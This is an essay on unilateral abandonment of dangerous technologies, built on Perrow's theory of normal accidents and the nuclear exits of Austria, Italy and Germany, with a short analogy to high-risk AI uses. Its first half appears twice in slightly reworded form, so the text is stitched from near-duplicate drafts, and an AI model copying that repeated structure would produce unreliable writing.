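# Whether one country can give up high-risk AI uses while its rivals keep them

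## Perrow's advice to abandon some technologies, and what changes when only one country follows it

Unilateral abandonment means that one country or company decides to stop using or making a technology without any promise that others will stop. Austria's voters chose to abandon nuclear power in a 1978 referendum, and several other countries have since abandoned it too. Governments and companies now face a similar choice over high-risk uses of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning those whose failure or abuse could cause severe harm. These include weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, mass surveillance, and developing the most capable models. (The European Union's AI Act uses "high-risk" in a narrower legal sense.) The choice is hard because a country's military and commercial rivals may carry on after it stops, and some of the harm they cause may reach it anyway.

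The classic argument for giving up a technology altogether comes from Charles Perrow, a Yale sociologist who studied organisations. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 led him to study accidents in general. He found no coherent theory of them in engineering or social science, and he tried to supply one in *Normal Accidents* (1984).

### Accidents that no designer can rule out

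Perrow's explanation rests on two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, two or more small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators cannot understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, processes run fast and in a fixed order, with little slack, so trouble spreads before anyone can isolate it. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, some combination of failures will eventually get past every safeguard. He called such accidents "normal" because they are inevitable in that system, even if they are rare. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, he compares them to dying, which is normal even though each person does it only once.

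Perrow's model case was Three Mile Island, and Dick Piccard's 2011 review of *Normal Accidents* describes what happened there. Two pumps in the plant's secondary cooling system stopped, probably because about a cup of leaked water had set off a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but valves left shut since maintenance two days earlier blocked their flow, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have warned the operators. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. The light on the control panel showed only that the valve had been signaled to close, so the operators thought it was closed while a third of the coolant drained out over 140 minutes. All four failures occurred within the first thirteen seconds. The operators then cut back the emergency water supply, as they had been trained to do, and more than half of the core melted. In his encyclopedia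 article *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow adds that three of the four failures had happened before and that the staff could easily have coped with any one of them alone.

Perrow argued against relying on more safety devices, because a backup deals only with the failures its designer thought of and every extra component adds new ways for parts to interact. He cited E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who had found that redundant parts were the nuclear industry's main line of defence and also a main source of its failures. Perrow also saw a limit to better management, because he could find no way for an organisation to combine central control with freedom for operators to act on their own judgement. Tight coupling requires central control because only the top of the organisation can see the whole system, but when the system is also complex, operators need that freedom because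 only they can work out what a strange combination of small faults is doing.

Proponents of High Reliability Theory, the main competitor to Perrow's theory, argue that training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at all levels can keep dangerous systems safe. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear defence system and, according to Perrow, found High Reliability Theory inadequate.

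Perrow himself acknowledged that system accidents, in his strict sense, are a small minority of accidents. American nuclear operators filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year. He estimated that about a tenth of these were accidents and that perhaps 5 or 10 per cent of those were system accidents, or some 15 to 30 a year, nearly all harmless to the public. Most of the famous disasters fall outside his theory. He attributed Bhopal and Chernobyl to large, avoidable mistakes, and in The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents* he said that Fukushima was not a normal accident either and that someone could have prevented it.

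So Perrow's case against nuclear power depends on complexity, coupling and the further claim that real organisations will go on making avoidable mistakes. He had many examples of such mistakes. Perrow (2011), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes how the US nuclear regulator sharply increased its inspections after some embarrassing near misses. A senator who took large donations from the industry then threatened to halve the regulator's budget, and the inspections went down again.

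### Tolerate, restrict or abandon

Perrow sorted technologies by their catastrophic potential, counting both system accidents and ordinary component failures, and by the cost of the alternatives. He advised people to tolerate and improve technologies with low catastrophic potential or expensive alternatives, including chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road safety. He advised restricting a middle group, which included some marine transport and DNA research. He advised abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, which he judged could cause vast catastrophes and had cheap enough alternatives.

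Perrow based this sorting on more than his accident theory. Chemical plants are also complex and tightly coupled, but he tolerated them because he expected their disasters to kill hundreds, where a reactor or a warhead might kill thousands or millions, and because society would struggle to do without them. He also considered who the victims would be. A nuclear disaster would mostly harm bystanders and future generations, who have no say in the risks they run, while operators and passengers have some.

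Perrow admitted that the weighing was "impressionistic", and a review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* (1985) found his economics vague. He said little about the consequences of closing the reactors beyond that the disruption would be serious but might be better than an accident that contaminated a populated area.

Weapons belong in the same corner because they can go wrong by accident. In one false alarm Perrow describes, a faulty 46-cent chip caused American command posts to receive word of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines.

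Perrow's own view of nuclear power shows how a technology's place on the chart can change. In 1984 he listed solar power and "safe coal-fired plants" among the alternatives, and wrote that they carried no catastrophic potential. By the age of 81, some years before Fukushima, he told IEEE Spectrum, in *A Career That's No Accident*, that reactors could be made safer than he had thought and that he had come to fear global warming more. Reactors had moved a little on one axis of the chart, and coal had moved a long way on the other. Within weeks of the Fukushima accident, Perrow (2011), in *Fukushima, risk, and probability*, ranked nuclear plants second only to nuclear bombs among the dangerous things people build. In November 2011, Perrow (2011) wrote that some complex systems are "just too dangerous to exist".

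### When only one country stops

Neither axis accounts for what other countries do. Perrow wrote for society at large, and above all against the elites who, in his view, had built these systems and could also dismantle them. On the book's last page, reproduced in CAIDA's *normal accidents*, he warns against the belief that military superiority and private profits are worth the risks. Those are the same reasons a rival has for keeping these systems.

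Perrow mentioned unilateral action in passing. He included unilateral nuclear disarmament in a list of liberal and leftist proposals that he thought corporate and military leaders would never dare to try. He called it "a risky venture" that could reduce the danger of nuclear accidents and improve economic prospects. He was criticizing a double standard in which people who praise risk-taking on reactors and missiles turn timid about guaranteed incomes. The remark offers little guidance to a government because it addresses accidents and the economy but omits armed rivals, which most governments would give as their reason for keeping the weapons.

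Perrow's fullest argument about competition concerns genetic engineering, where American and Japanese firms were racing to market. American investors could argue that they would lose unless they worked under looser safety standards. Perrow replied that the public would enjoy the same benefits whichever country's firms it bought them from, and that the lower risk of a catastrophe would more than outweigh the private losses. This is a good argument, but it depends on two conditions. The benefit has to be something a country can buy from foreigners, which is true of a drug but not of a rival's military advantage. The harm also has to stay roughly where the work happens. If a dangerous organism could escape from a Japanese laboratory and reach California, American restraint would reduce the risk less than Perrow supposed. He knew that harm can cross borders, since he mentions acid rain drifting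 into Canada, but he did not allow for this in his reply about Japan.

The book also contains a case of displacement, in which an activity that one country has kept out is taken up by someone else, or by the same firm elsewhere. The Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche knew that making one of its products gave off dioxin. By Perrow's account, it would not allow production in Switzerland and had the work done at Seveso in northern Italy, where the reactor blew up and dioxin drifted over the neighbouring community. No Swiss law forced the company to do this, but its choice still made Switzerland safer and exposed Italians to the dioxin.

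Acting alone can also change the cost of the alternatives, which seems to me the most serious difficulty in applying Perrow's advice to a single country.

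## Perrow's advice to abandon some technologies, and what changes when only one country follows it

Unilateral abandonment is the decision of one country or company to stop using or making a technology without any promise that others will stop. Austria's voters decided to give up nuclear power in a 1978 referendum, and several other countries have since decided to do so too. Governments and companies now face a similar choice over high-risk uses of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning uses whose failure or abuse could cause severe harm. These include weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, mass surveillance, and the development of the most capable models. (The European Union's AI Act uses "high-risk" in a narrower legal sense.) The choice is hard because a country's military and commercial rivals may carry on after it stops, and some of the harm they cause may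 reach it anyway.

The classic argument for giving up a technology altogether comes from Charles Perrow, a Yale sociologist who studied organisations. The March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania led him to study accidents in general. He found no coherent theory of them in engineering or social science, so he tried to supply one in *Normal Accidents* (1984).

### Accidents that no designer can rule out

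Perrow's explanation rests on two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that two or more small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators cannot understand at the time. Tight coupling means that processes run fast and in a fixed order, with little slack, so trouble spreads before anyone can isolate it. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, some combination of failures will eventually get past every safeguard. He called such accidents "normal" because the system cannot escape them, however rare they are, and in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* he compares them to death, which is normal even though each person dies only once.

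Three Mile Island was Perrow's model case, and Dick Piccard's review of *Normal Accidents* (2011) describes how the accident unfolded. Two pumps in the plant's secondary cooling system stopped, probably because a cup or so of leaked water had set off a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but pushed against valves that had stayed shut since maintenance two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have warned the operators. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it but then stuck open. The light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was closed while a third of the coolant drained away over 140 minutes. All four failures occurred within the first thirteen seconds. The operators then cut back the emergency water supply, as they had been trained to do, and more than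 half of the core melted. In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow adds that three of the four failures had happened before and that the staff could easily have coped with any one of them alone.

Perrow argued against relying on more safety devices because a backup deals only with the failures its designer thought of, and every extra component creates new ways for things to interact. He cited E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who had found that redundant parts were both the main line of defence and the main source of failure. Perrow also saw a problem with relying on better management. Tight coupling requires central control, because only the top of the organisation can see the whole system, but complexity requires that operators be free to act on the spot, because only they can work out what a strange combination of small faults is doing. He could find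 no way for an organisation to have both.

Researchers who favour High Reliability Theory, the main competitor to Perrow's theory, disagree with him. They emphasise training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level as the way to run dangerous systems. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear defence system and, according to Perrow, found High Reliability Theory inadequate.

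A more awkward problem is that, by Perrow's own figures, system accidents in his strict sense are a small minority. American nuclear operators filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year. He estimated that about a tenth of these were accidents and that perhaps 5 or 10 per cent of those were system accidents, or some 15 to 30 a year. As far as Piccard knew, no accident at an American plant had claimed victims other than people working there. Most of the famous disasters fall outside the theory. Perrow blamed Bhopal and Chernobyl on large, avoidable mistakes, and in The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents* he said that Fukushima was not a normal accident either.

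So Perrow's case against nuclear power needs, besides complexity and coupling, the claim that real organisations will keep making avoidable mistakes. He had plenty of evidence for it. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Perrow (2011) describes how the US nuclear regulator sharply increased its inspections after some embarrassing near misses. It cut them back after Senator Pete Domenici, who received large donations from the industry, threatened to halve its budget.

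### Tolerate, restrict or abandon

Perrow sorted technologies by their catastrophic potential, counting both system accidents and component failures, and by the cost of their alternatives. He advised tolerating and improving those with low catastrophic potential or expensive alternatives, a group that included chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road safety. He put some marine transport and DNA research in a middle group to be restricted. He advised abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons because he judged that they could cause vast catastrophes and that their alternatives were cheap enough.

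The accident theory alone does not explain this sorting. Chemical plants are complex and tightly coupled too, but Perrow tolerated them, partly because he expected their disasters to kill hundreds, where a reactor or a warhead might kill thousands or millions. He also gave weight to who the victims are, because operators and passengers mostly have some say in the risks they run, while bystanders and future generations have none.

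Perrow admitted that his weighing of the technologies was "impressionistic", and a review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* (1985) found his economics vague. The reviewer could quote little more on the cost of closing the reactors than Perrow's view that the disruption would be serious but might be better than an accident that contaminated a populated area.

Weapons belong in the same category because they can go wrong by accident. In one of the false alarms Perrow describes, a faulty 46-cent chip caused American command posts to receive warnings of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines.

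A technology's place on the chart can change, as Perrow's own view of nuclear power shows. In 1984 he listed solar power and "safe coal-fired plants" among the alternatives, which he said had no catastrophic potential. By the age of 81, some years before Fukushima, he had changed his mind. He told IEEE Spectrum, in *A Career That's No Accident*, that engineers could make reactors safer than he had thought and that he had come to fear global warming more. Reactors had moved a little on one axis, and coal no longer looked like an easy alternative. Within weeks of the Fukushima accident, Perrow (2011), in *Fukushima, risk, and probability*, ranked nuclear plants second only to nuclear bombs among the dangerous things people build. That November, Perrow (2011) wrote that some complex systems are "just too dangerous to exist".

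### When only one country stops

Neither axis measures what other countries do. Perrow wrote for society at large, and above all against the elites who, in his view, had built these systems and could change or abandon them. In the book's closing passage, reproduced in CAIDA's *normal accidents*, he warns against believing that military superiority and private profits are worth the risks. A rival has these same reasons to keep using the technologies.

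Perrow mentioned unilateral action briefly, listing unilateral nuclear disarmament among proposals from liberals and leftists that he thought corporate and military risk-takers would not want to try. He called it "a risky venture" that could reduce the danger of nuclear accidents and improve economic prospects. He was criticizing a double standard in which people who praise risk-taking with reactors and missiles become timid about guaranteed incomes. The remark is thin as advice to a government because it covers accidents and money but not the armed rival, which is the reason most governments would give for keeping the weapons.

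Perrow came closer to the problem of competition when he discussed genetic engineering, which American and Japanese firms were racing to bring to market. American investors could argue that they would lose unless they worked under looser safety standards. Perrow replied that the public would enjoy the same benefits whichever country's firms it bought them from, and that the lower risk of a catastrophe would more than make up for the private losses. This is a good argument, but it depends on two conditions. The benefit has to be something a country can buy from foreigners, such as a drug but not a rival's military advantage. The harm also has to stay roughly where the work happens. If a dangerous organism could escape from a Japanese laboratory and reach California, American restraint would reduce the risk less than Perrow supposed.

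The book also contains a clear case of displacement, in which an activity that stops or never starts in one place goes on elsewhere. The Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche knew that one of its pesticides gave off dioxin as a by-product. By Perrow's account, it would not allow production in Switzerland and had the work done at Seveso in northern Italy, where the reactor exploded and the poison drifted over the neighbouring community. This was a company's choice rather than a Swiss ban, but it still moved the risk from Switzerland to Italy.

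Acting alone can also change the cost of the alternatives. A country that gives up nuclear power needs another source of electricity, whose price depends rather little on whether its neighbours keep their reactors. But a country that gives up a weapon has to face armed rivals without it, unless they give it up too. Perrow's case for abandoning a weapon can therefore hold for the world as a whole and still be far from holding for any single country. Uses of AI differ in the same way. A city that gives up facial recognition mostly bears the consequences itself, whoever else keeps using it, while how much an army loses by giving up autonomous weapons depends largely on its enemies.

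### Four questions and some arithmetic

Whether a country gains by stopping alone therefore varies by technology. It depends on which risks end at home, which still arrive from abroad, who takes over the activity, and whether other countries follow.

A little algebra connects the first three. Suppose an activity carries risk R at home, all of it falling on the country itself. The country stops, and others take up a share d of the activity, the displaced share. Let k be the new operator's risk per unit of activity compared with the old one's, so that k = 2 means twice as dangerous. Let s be the cross-border share, the fraction of the harm from the activity abroad that falls on the country that gave it up. Stopping removes R and creates a new risk of dkR elsewhere, of which sdkR comes back across the border. Hence:

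- world risk changes by −R(1 − dk);
- the country's own risk changes by −R(1 − sdk).

Take R = 10, d = 0.6 and k = 2. Others take up six tenths of the activity and run it twice as dangerously, so a new risk of 12 replaces the old risk of 10, and world risk rises by 2. If only a tenth of the foreign harm crosses the border (s = 0.1), the country takes back 1.2 and its own risk falls by 8.8. If all of it does (s = 1), its own risk rises by 2, the same as the world's. With R = 10 throughout, other values give these changes:

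| Displaced share d | Relative risk k | World risk | Own risk if s = 0.1 | Own risk if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 0.6 | 1 | −4 | −9.4 | −4 |
| 0.6 | 2 | +2 | −8.8 | +2 |
| 1 | 2 | +10 | −8 | +10 |

When harm stays local, a country can greatly reduce its own risk by stopping, even if this makes the world more dangerous. With d = 0.6 and s = 0.1, its own risk would rise only if the new operators were more than about seventeen times as dangerous as the old. When harm spreads freely across borders, stopping lowers both the country's risk and the world's if dk is below 1, and raises both if dk is above 1.

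Perrow's examples give some idea of how widely k can vary. He quotes an airline accident rate for Africa 26 times that of the United States, and he thought European reactors were safer than the privately owned plants of America and Japan. He also blamed global competition for production pressures that make small failures more common, which suggests that a competitor hurrying to fill a gap may be a worse operator than the one it replaces. But the new operator can also be better. Perrow reports that Canada's CANDU reactors are said to be safer than American designs, though less efficient.

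Perrow also describes how chemical companies give their most dangerous maintenance to outside contractors with less experienced workers, then leave the contractors' deaths out of their own safety records. "Both risks and statistics are thus exported," he writes. Similarly, a government that counts only the accidents inside its borders will overestimate its own restraint.

The numbers in the example are invented, and the formulas leave out several factors. They measure only changes in risk, so they exclude the risk that foreigners were already causing. If that risk were 90 and all of it reached the country, giving up a domestic risk of 10 would leave nine tenths of the danger in place, even with no displacement. The formulas also omit any new risk from whatever the country uses instead, such as the coal that Perrow came to worry about. They hold d and k fixed, although rivals in a race may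 speed up or slow down when a competitor drops out. They also leave out imitation, the fourth question, which could reverse the result. If a second country gave up an equal risk of 10 and nobody took over its share, world risk would fall by 8 instead of rising by 2.

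## Austria and Italy vote out nuclear power

Austria gave up nuclear power when it already had a finished reactor. A consortium of power companies built the plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube in Lower Austria, between 1972 and 1977. According to Austria-Forum's encyclopedia entry *Atomenergie*, the plant had a planned output of 730 megawatts, and the government's 1976 energy plan called for three nuclear plants in all. Zwentendorf never produced electricity, and nobody built the other two.

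Scientists and politicians had wanted the programme more than the power companies did. Bayer, in *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, a history of the dispute, found that the companies hesitated because they could still expand cheap hydropower and because Austria had no uranium deposits. The consortium said in a television advertisement that Austria did have uranium, according to *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, a text from hdgö, the museum of Austrian history in Vienna. Politicians feared that Austria was falling behind the rest of Europe in a promising industry, and they expected nuclear power to keep electricity cheap and protect jobs. In the early 1970s more than half the people in the region supported the plant, and over 30 per cent did not mind either way.

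Local protests grew into a national movement by 1976. The government responded with an information campaign, assuming that its critics knew too little, but the critics filled the halls and challenged the invited experts in front of reporters. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat, wanted the conservative People's Party to share responsibility for starting the plant. In the summer of 1978 the party's leader, Josef Taus, broke off talks with him and took a position that both wings of the party could accept, supporting nuclear power in principle but only once the safety questions were answered. Kreisky had enough seats to go ahead without the People's Party but did not want to take the blame alone, so he called a referendum. He then hinted that he might resign if he lost. According to hdgö's *1974–1978*, this made People's Party members campaign harder against the plant.

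On 5 November 1978, 50.47 per cent of voters rejected the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, a margin of about 30,000 votes on a turnout of 64 per cent. Polls had predicted a clear Yes. Bayer attributes the upset mainly to the People's Party, which told its supporters to follow their consciences instead of asking them to vote for the plant. Many people in its strongholds stayed at home. Geography also mattered. In Vorarlberg, where residents had already fought a planned Swiss reactor a few kilometres over the border, 84.4 per cent voted No, while in Burgenland, at the other end of the country, 59.8 per cent voted Yes. The margin was so small that the result might have been reversed without almost any one of these causes, so it is hard to prove that the party's decision counted most.

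In December 1978 parliament unanimously passed the Atomsperrgesetz, a law that banned nuclear power in Austria. Both large parties accepted that only another referendum could undo it.

### How Austria came to agree with its own vote

The vote did not fully settle whether Austria would use nuclear power. The owners kept 200 employees at Zwentendorf and held the plant in working condition until 1985, according to Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf*, a history of the building. In the early 1980s, opinion polls swung clearly towards nuclear power. Trade unions led a fairly successful petition for it in 1980, while a People's Party petition against it fell short of expectations.

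Kreisky's successor, Fred Sinowatz, tried to arrange a second referendum with the People's Party. The Social Democrats had said this would need a two-thirds majority in parliament, and on 21 March 1985 they got 91 votes to 90, some thirty short. Bayer thinks it plausible that People's Party leaders refused because the Social Democrats would have claimed any agreement as a victory. Although half the reactor core at Three Mile Island had melted in 1979, Franz Köck, a Social Democrat, told parliament during the debate that more than 350 nuclear plants were running worldwide and that there had been no accident at all.

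The owners agreed to liquidate the company that same month. They began selling the fuel rods and other parts, and some of the trained staff found work in Germany's nuclear industry. The venture cost about 14 billion schillings (roughly €1 billion) from construction to liquidation, though Nonument gives the same figure for construction alone.

Thirteen months after the failed vote, the Chernobyl reactor exploded. Within days of learning how bad the accident was, both candidates for the Austrian presidency, the mayor of Vienna and Sinowatz had declared Zwentendorf finished. Bayer argues that the dispute ended only then, and that politicians began to describe the 1978 vote as the moment the nation had turned against nuclear power. He concludes that parties, together with the unions and business associations that share in Austrian policymaking, created the national consensus largely from above.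 He credits the protest movement with forcing the issue onto the agenda in the 1970s but finds that it had almost no influence after the referendum.

Bayer worked mainly from records of parliamentary debates, which are bound to show more about what parties did than about what people said at home. Still, the swing in the polls and the 1985 vote make it hard to believe that the country had made up its mind in 1978. For more than six years, Austria's ban depended on a two-thirds requirement and the rivalry between two parties. It has since become much firmer, and the federal constitution now forbids anyone to start up a nuclear plant.

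Austria also had no running nuclear plant to replace, so it only had to meet future demand in another way. It did so with more hydropower, imports, and a coal-fired plant at Dürnrohr, close to the idle Zwentendorf reactor. But protesters opposed a planned hydroelectric plant at Hainburg in 1984, and their campaign, like the one against Zwentendorf, helped create Austria's Green party. Coal caused air pollution and carbon emissions, so Austria still took on part of the risk it had avoided at Zwentendorf, in a less dramatic form.

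### Three Italian questions that did not ask about an exit

Italy had been generating nuclear electricity since the 1960s. It had operated four reactors, and its energy plan of 1975 provided for eight more on four new sites. Chernobyl made these plans unpopular, but opponents could not simply ask the public whether to abandon nuclear power, because Italian voters can only repeal existing laws, or parts of them, in a referendum of this kind. The promoters therefore chose three legal provisions that supported the nuclear programme and put them to a vote on 8 and 9 November 1987. Certifico's *I referendum abrogativi nucleare del 1987*, a summary on an Italian regulatory website, lists the results:

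| What a Yes vote would repeal | Yes |
|---|---|
| The state's power to choose a site for a nuclear plant when a municipality had not granted one | 80.6% |
| Payments to municipalities and regions that hosted such plants | 79.7% |
| The right of ENEL, the state electricity company, to take part in building nuclear plants abroad | 71.9% |

The ballot wording was more technical than the table suggests. The second question asked voters whether to repeal paragraphs 1 to 12 of a 1983 law on contributions to places with power plants "fuelled by fuels other than hydrocarbons" (Comune di Rimini, 2022). None of the three ballots asked voters whether to close a reactor or ban new ones.

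Italy did both because most people had treated the vote as one on nuclear power. The day after the polls closed, L'Unità (1987), the Communist Party's newspaper, conceded that the word "nuclear" could not appear in the questions, but said that everyone had called this the nuclear referendum. It warned politicians against hypocritical attempts to evade the result. According to la Repubblica (1987), parties with about 95 per cent of the vote backed Yes in four of that day's five referendums. On the fifth, about ENEL's work abroad, parties representing about 43 per cent of the electorate favoured No, but No won only 28 per cent. The Christian Democrats had campaigned for No on that question, largely to protect Superphénix, a French reactor project in which ENEL was a partner.

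Later assessments attribute much of the exit to the politicians' own decision. The Senato della Repubblica's *Dossier 273*, a briefing for senators, says that there were hardly any legal obstacles to nuclear power between 1987 and 2008, and that reading the three Yes votes as a ban was a political choice. The historical article *L'ultimo respiro del nucleare italiano* similarly attributes that reading to part of the ruling class and part of the public. These assessments are right about the law but understate the votes' practical effect. Afterward, a government that wanted a new reactor could neither pay a town to accept it nor overrule a town that refused, and few towns were likely to volunteer a year after Chernobyl.

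By 1990 Italy had closed all its reactors. It came to rely heavily on imported energy, and according to an Associated Press report in Știrile ProTV's *Giorgia Meloni a scris istorie*, it is now one of Europe's largest consumers of electricity from its neighbours' nuclear plants. How far Italy displaced nuclear generation to other countries is uncertain, because some of those foreign reactors would have run anyway. But Italian customers helped to pay for them, even though the vote on the third referendum question barred ENEL from joint nuclear ventures abroad until 2004.

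### A second No, and a law for a return

Silvio Berlusconi's government tried to revive nuclear power in 2008 and 2009. A small opposition party, Italia dei Valori, requested a referendum to stop it, and the Constitutional Court allowed the vote in January 2011, as VareseNews' *Referendum nucleare, ecco come e perché* (2011) reported. This time, the main provision that the promoters wanted to repeal explicitly provided for "nuclear energy production plants" on national territory, as quoted in the court's *Sentenza n. 28 2011* (2011). The Fukushima accident happened in March, and in June 94 per cent of voters rejected the return to nuclear power, according to *Италия прави нова стъпка към завръщането на ядрената енергия*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа.

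Fifteen years later, Italy began another attempt to return to nuclear power. The lower house approved a government bill on 4 June 2026 by 155 votes to 86, and the Senate followed on 23 September by 81 to 51, according to Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026). Among the opposition parties, the Democratic Party, the Five Star Movement and the Greens and Left voted against the bill, while the centrist party Azione voted for it. The bill became Law No. 169 of 2026 and took effect on 15 October.

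The new law gives the government twelve months to write decrees on licensing, safety, waste and the choice of sites, but does not itself authorise any plant or choose any site. The government may also create an independent nuclear safety authority, according to ADVANT Nctm's *The Return Of Sustainable Nuclear Power* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Italy's national energy plan expects the first new nuclear power around 2035. By 2050 the plan foresees 8 to 16 gigawatts, enough for 11 to 22 per cent of electricity demand, according to Teleborsa's *Nucleare, il Senato approva in via definitiva il ddl delega* (2026).

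The timetable has become less certain. In September the energy minister, Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, promised the decrees "for certain" by the end of the year. On 2 December he promised only that the framework would be complete before the end of the current parliament, as ANSA's *Nucleare* reported. Two days later he said the drafts were practically ready. They still had to pass legal and budget checks before regional and local governments and parliamentary committees gave their opinions, according to ANSA's *Pichetto Fratin, 'su nucleare green pronta proposta di decreti attuativi'*.

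The government may also face another referendum, though Pichetto Fratin said in Sky TG24's *Pichetto Fratin* (2026) that this did not worry him. He has some reason for confidence, since a June 2026 poll found about 55 per cent support for plants with new technology. But both earlier Italian votes came soon after a nuclear accident abroad, and a poll taken in a year without one is a poor guide to how people would vote after another. Italy also still has no permanent store for the waste from its first reactors.

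### Why both countries could stop alone

Austria and Italy removed the risk of a reactor accident on their own soil, though some risk remained from old fuel and waste. They could do nothing about reactors in other countries, which is why Austria later fought long disputes with its neighbours. There is little sign that either country's example led others to follow. Italy voted nine years after Austria, but it was Chernobyl that changed Italian minds, and the same accident ended the argument in Austria.

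Both countries could give up nuclear power much more easily because they could get electricity in other ways. Perrow's argument about genetic engineering assumed that a country could buy the benefits of a technology from foreigners, and electricity fits that assumption almost perfectly. An Italian factory runs as well on imported electricity as on domestic electricity. In Libero Quotidiano's *Nucleare sostenibile, via libera del Senato alla delega al governo*, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni argues for the new law by complaining that Italy imports its neighbours' nuclear electricity but cannot make its own, and she promises less dependence on foreign countries.

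Fear of falling behind influenced the debates, especially in Austria. Friedrich König of the People's Party told parliament in March 1985 that the country could not shut itself off from international developments and was no more stupid than the Swiss. But the losses he had in mind were economic and fairly modest. A neighbour that kept its reactors gained no power to attack Austria, and it had good reason to sell Austria its surplus electricity. ENEL lost foreign business because of Italy's exit, but Italian industry stayed involved enough in nuclear power that ENEL, Ansaldo Energia and Leonardo now jointly own a company that is studying reactor designs for Italy's return to it.

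Both governments could also reverse their decisions, though doing so became harder with time. In 1985 Austria still had a complete plant and staff to maintain it, and a second referendum could have brought it into service. Italy, which has had no running reactor for over thirty years, has to rebuild far more. According to 24 часа, Pichetto Fratin expected the rules, the supervisory system, the choice of technology and the permits to take at least eight or nine years. Italy can wait that long because it can import electricity in the meantime. A country that had given up a weapon, and then found that a hostile neighbour had kept it, might not have that much time to rebuild.

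## Germany's nuclear phase-out and what replaced the lost generation

Germany gave up far more nuclear power than Austria or Italy. Its seventeen reactors produced about a quarter of its electricity before 2011, and the last of them shut down in April 2023. Other power plants had to replace the lost output hour by hour, and most of them burned coal, which causes deadly air pollution. A country can therefore exchange one domestic risk for another, whatever its rivals do. Germany is the best place to measure that exchange because its closures were large and some were sudden.

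### Twenty-three years of changing plans

The Social Democrats and the Greens formed a government in 1998 after agreeing to end nuclear power by law. According to the World Nuclear Association's industry profile *Nuclear Power in Germany*, the plants' owners held unlimited licences with strong legal guarantees, and the Greens threatened to cut those licences short without compensation if talks failed. The government and the owners announced a compromise in June 2000 and signed it in 2001. It capped the lifetime output of the nineteen reactors then running at 2,623 billion kilowatt-hours, according to World Nuclear News' *A guide*. This meant the last of them would close around 2022. In return, the owners got many years of undisturbed operation.

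Angela Merkel, who became chancellor in 2005, opposed the deal. In 2006 she called it "absurd to shut down technologically safe nuclear power plants", as reported by the German international broadcaster DW. Her second government extended the life of seven reactors by eight years and of the other ten by fourteen, according to the energy policy news service Clean Energy Wire (2021). The extension became law in December 2010.

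The extension of reactor lifetimes lasted three months. The Fukushima accident began on 11 March 2011, and within four days Merkel had suspended the extension and ordered the seven oldest reactors off the grid for three months. An estimated 250,000 people joined protests across the country over the following weeks. A government ethics commission then concluded that Germany could do without nuclear power within a decade. In August, parliament cancelled the extension and left eight reactors without permission to run, according to BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste safety. The other nine were to close in stages by the end of 2022.

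The energy crisis of 2022 delayed the final shutdowns by a few months. Robert Habeck, the Green economy minister, reluctantly agreed to keep two of the three remaining reactors on standby until mid-April 2023, while the finance minister, Christian Lindner, wanted all three to run well into 2024. According to DW's *Germany and nuclear power*, Chancellor Olaf Scholz settled the dispute by ordering all three to run until 15 April 2023, and they shut down that day.

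### What a closed reactor would have displaced

Finding out what replaced Germany's reactors requires comparing its electricity supply with what it would have been had they stayed open. Comparing supply before and after the closures can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose a country uses 100 units of electricity, 20 from a reactor, 10 from wind and 70 from coal. Over several years it builds enough turbines to raise wind power to 30 units, and it closes the reactor. Coal still supplies 70, so wind seems to have replaced the reactor and the closure seems to have done no harm. But if the reactor had stayed open, the new turbines would have cut coal to 50, so the closure caused 20 units of coal burning even though coal burning never rose.

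The right comparison is with Germany in the same years if the reactors had kept running. Researchers have to estimate this counterfactual because nobody can observe it.

They can do so because power markets use plants in a fairly regular order, starting with those that are cheapest to run and adding more expensive ones as demand rises. Wind and solar plants cost almost nothing to run, and German reactors cost about $10 per megawatt-hour. In 2010 the figure was about $54 for lignite (soft brown coal), $65 for hard coal and $78 for gas. When a reactor closes, coal plants, gas plants or foreign suppliers have to replace its power, because existing wind and solar plants already produce all that the weather allows.

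Costs and capacity also changed for reasons unrelated to the exit. Between 2011 and 2015 coal became much cheaper and gas more expensive, so coal would have gained on gas even without the exit. Companies also closed old fossil-fuel plants and opened new ones. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, first tried to exclude these influences by comparing hours with similar demand in the twelve months before and after 15 March 2011. Nuclear output fell by about 5 gigawatt-hours in an average hour. Hard coal output rose by 2 to 3, gas by about 2 and, when demand was low, lignite by about 1. The short window makes this a fairly clean test of the first shutdowns, but it leaves out the later ones, for which companies had years to prepare.

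### An estimate of Germany with its reactors still running

The three economists had hourly output for individual German power plants of more than 100 megawatts only from 2015 onwards, so they built a model of how each plant behaves to cover the whole period from 2010 to 2017. For all eight years they had data on electricity demand, weather, fuel and carbon prices, and the features of each plant. They treated every border crossing as a power plant, so 100 megawatt-hours arriving from France counted as 100 produced at the crossing.

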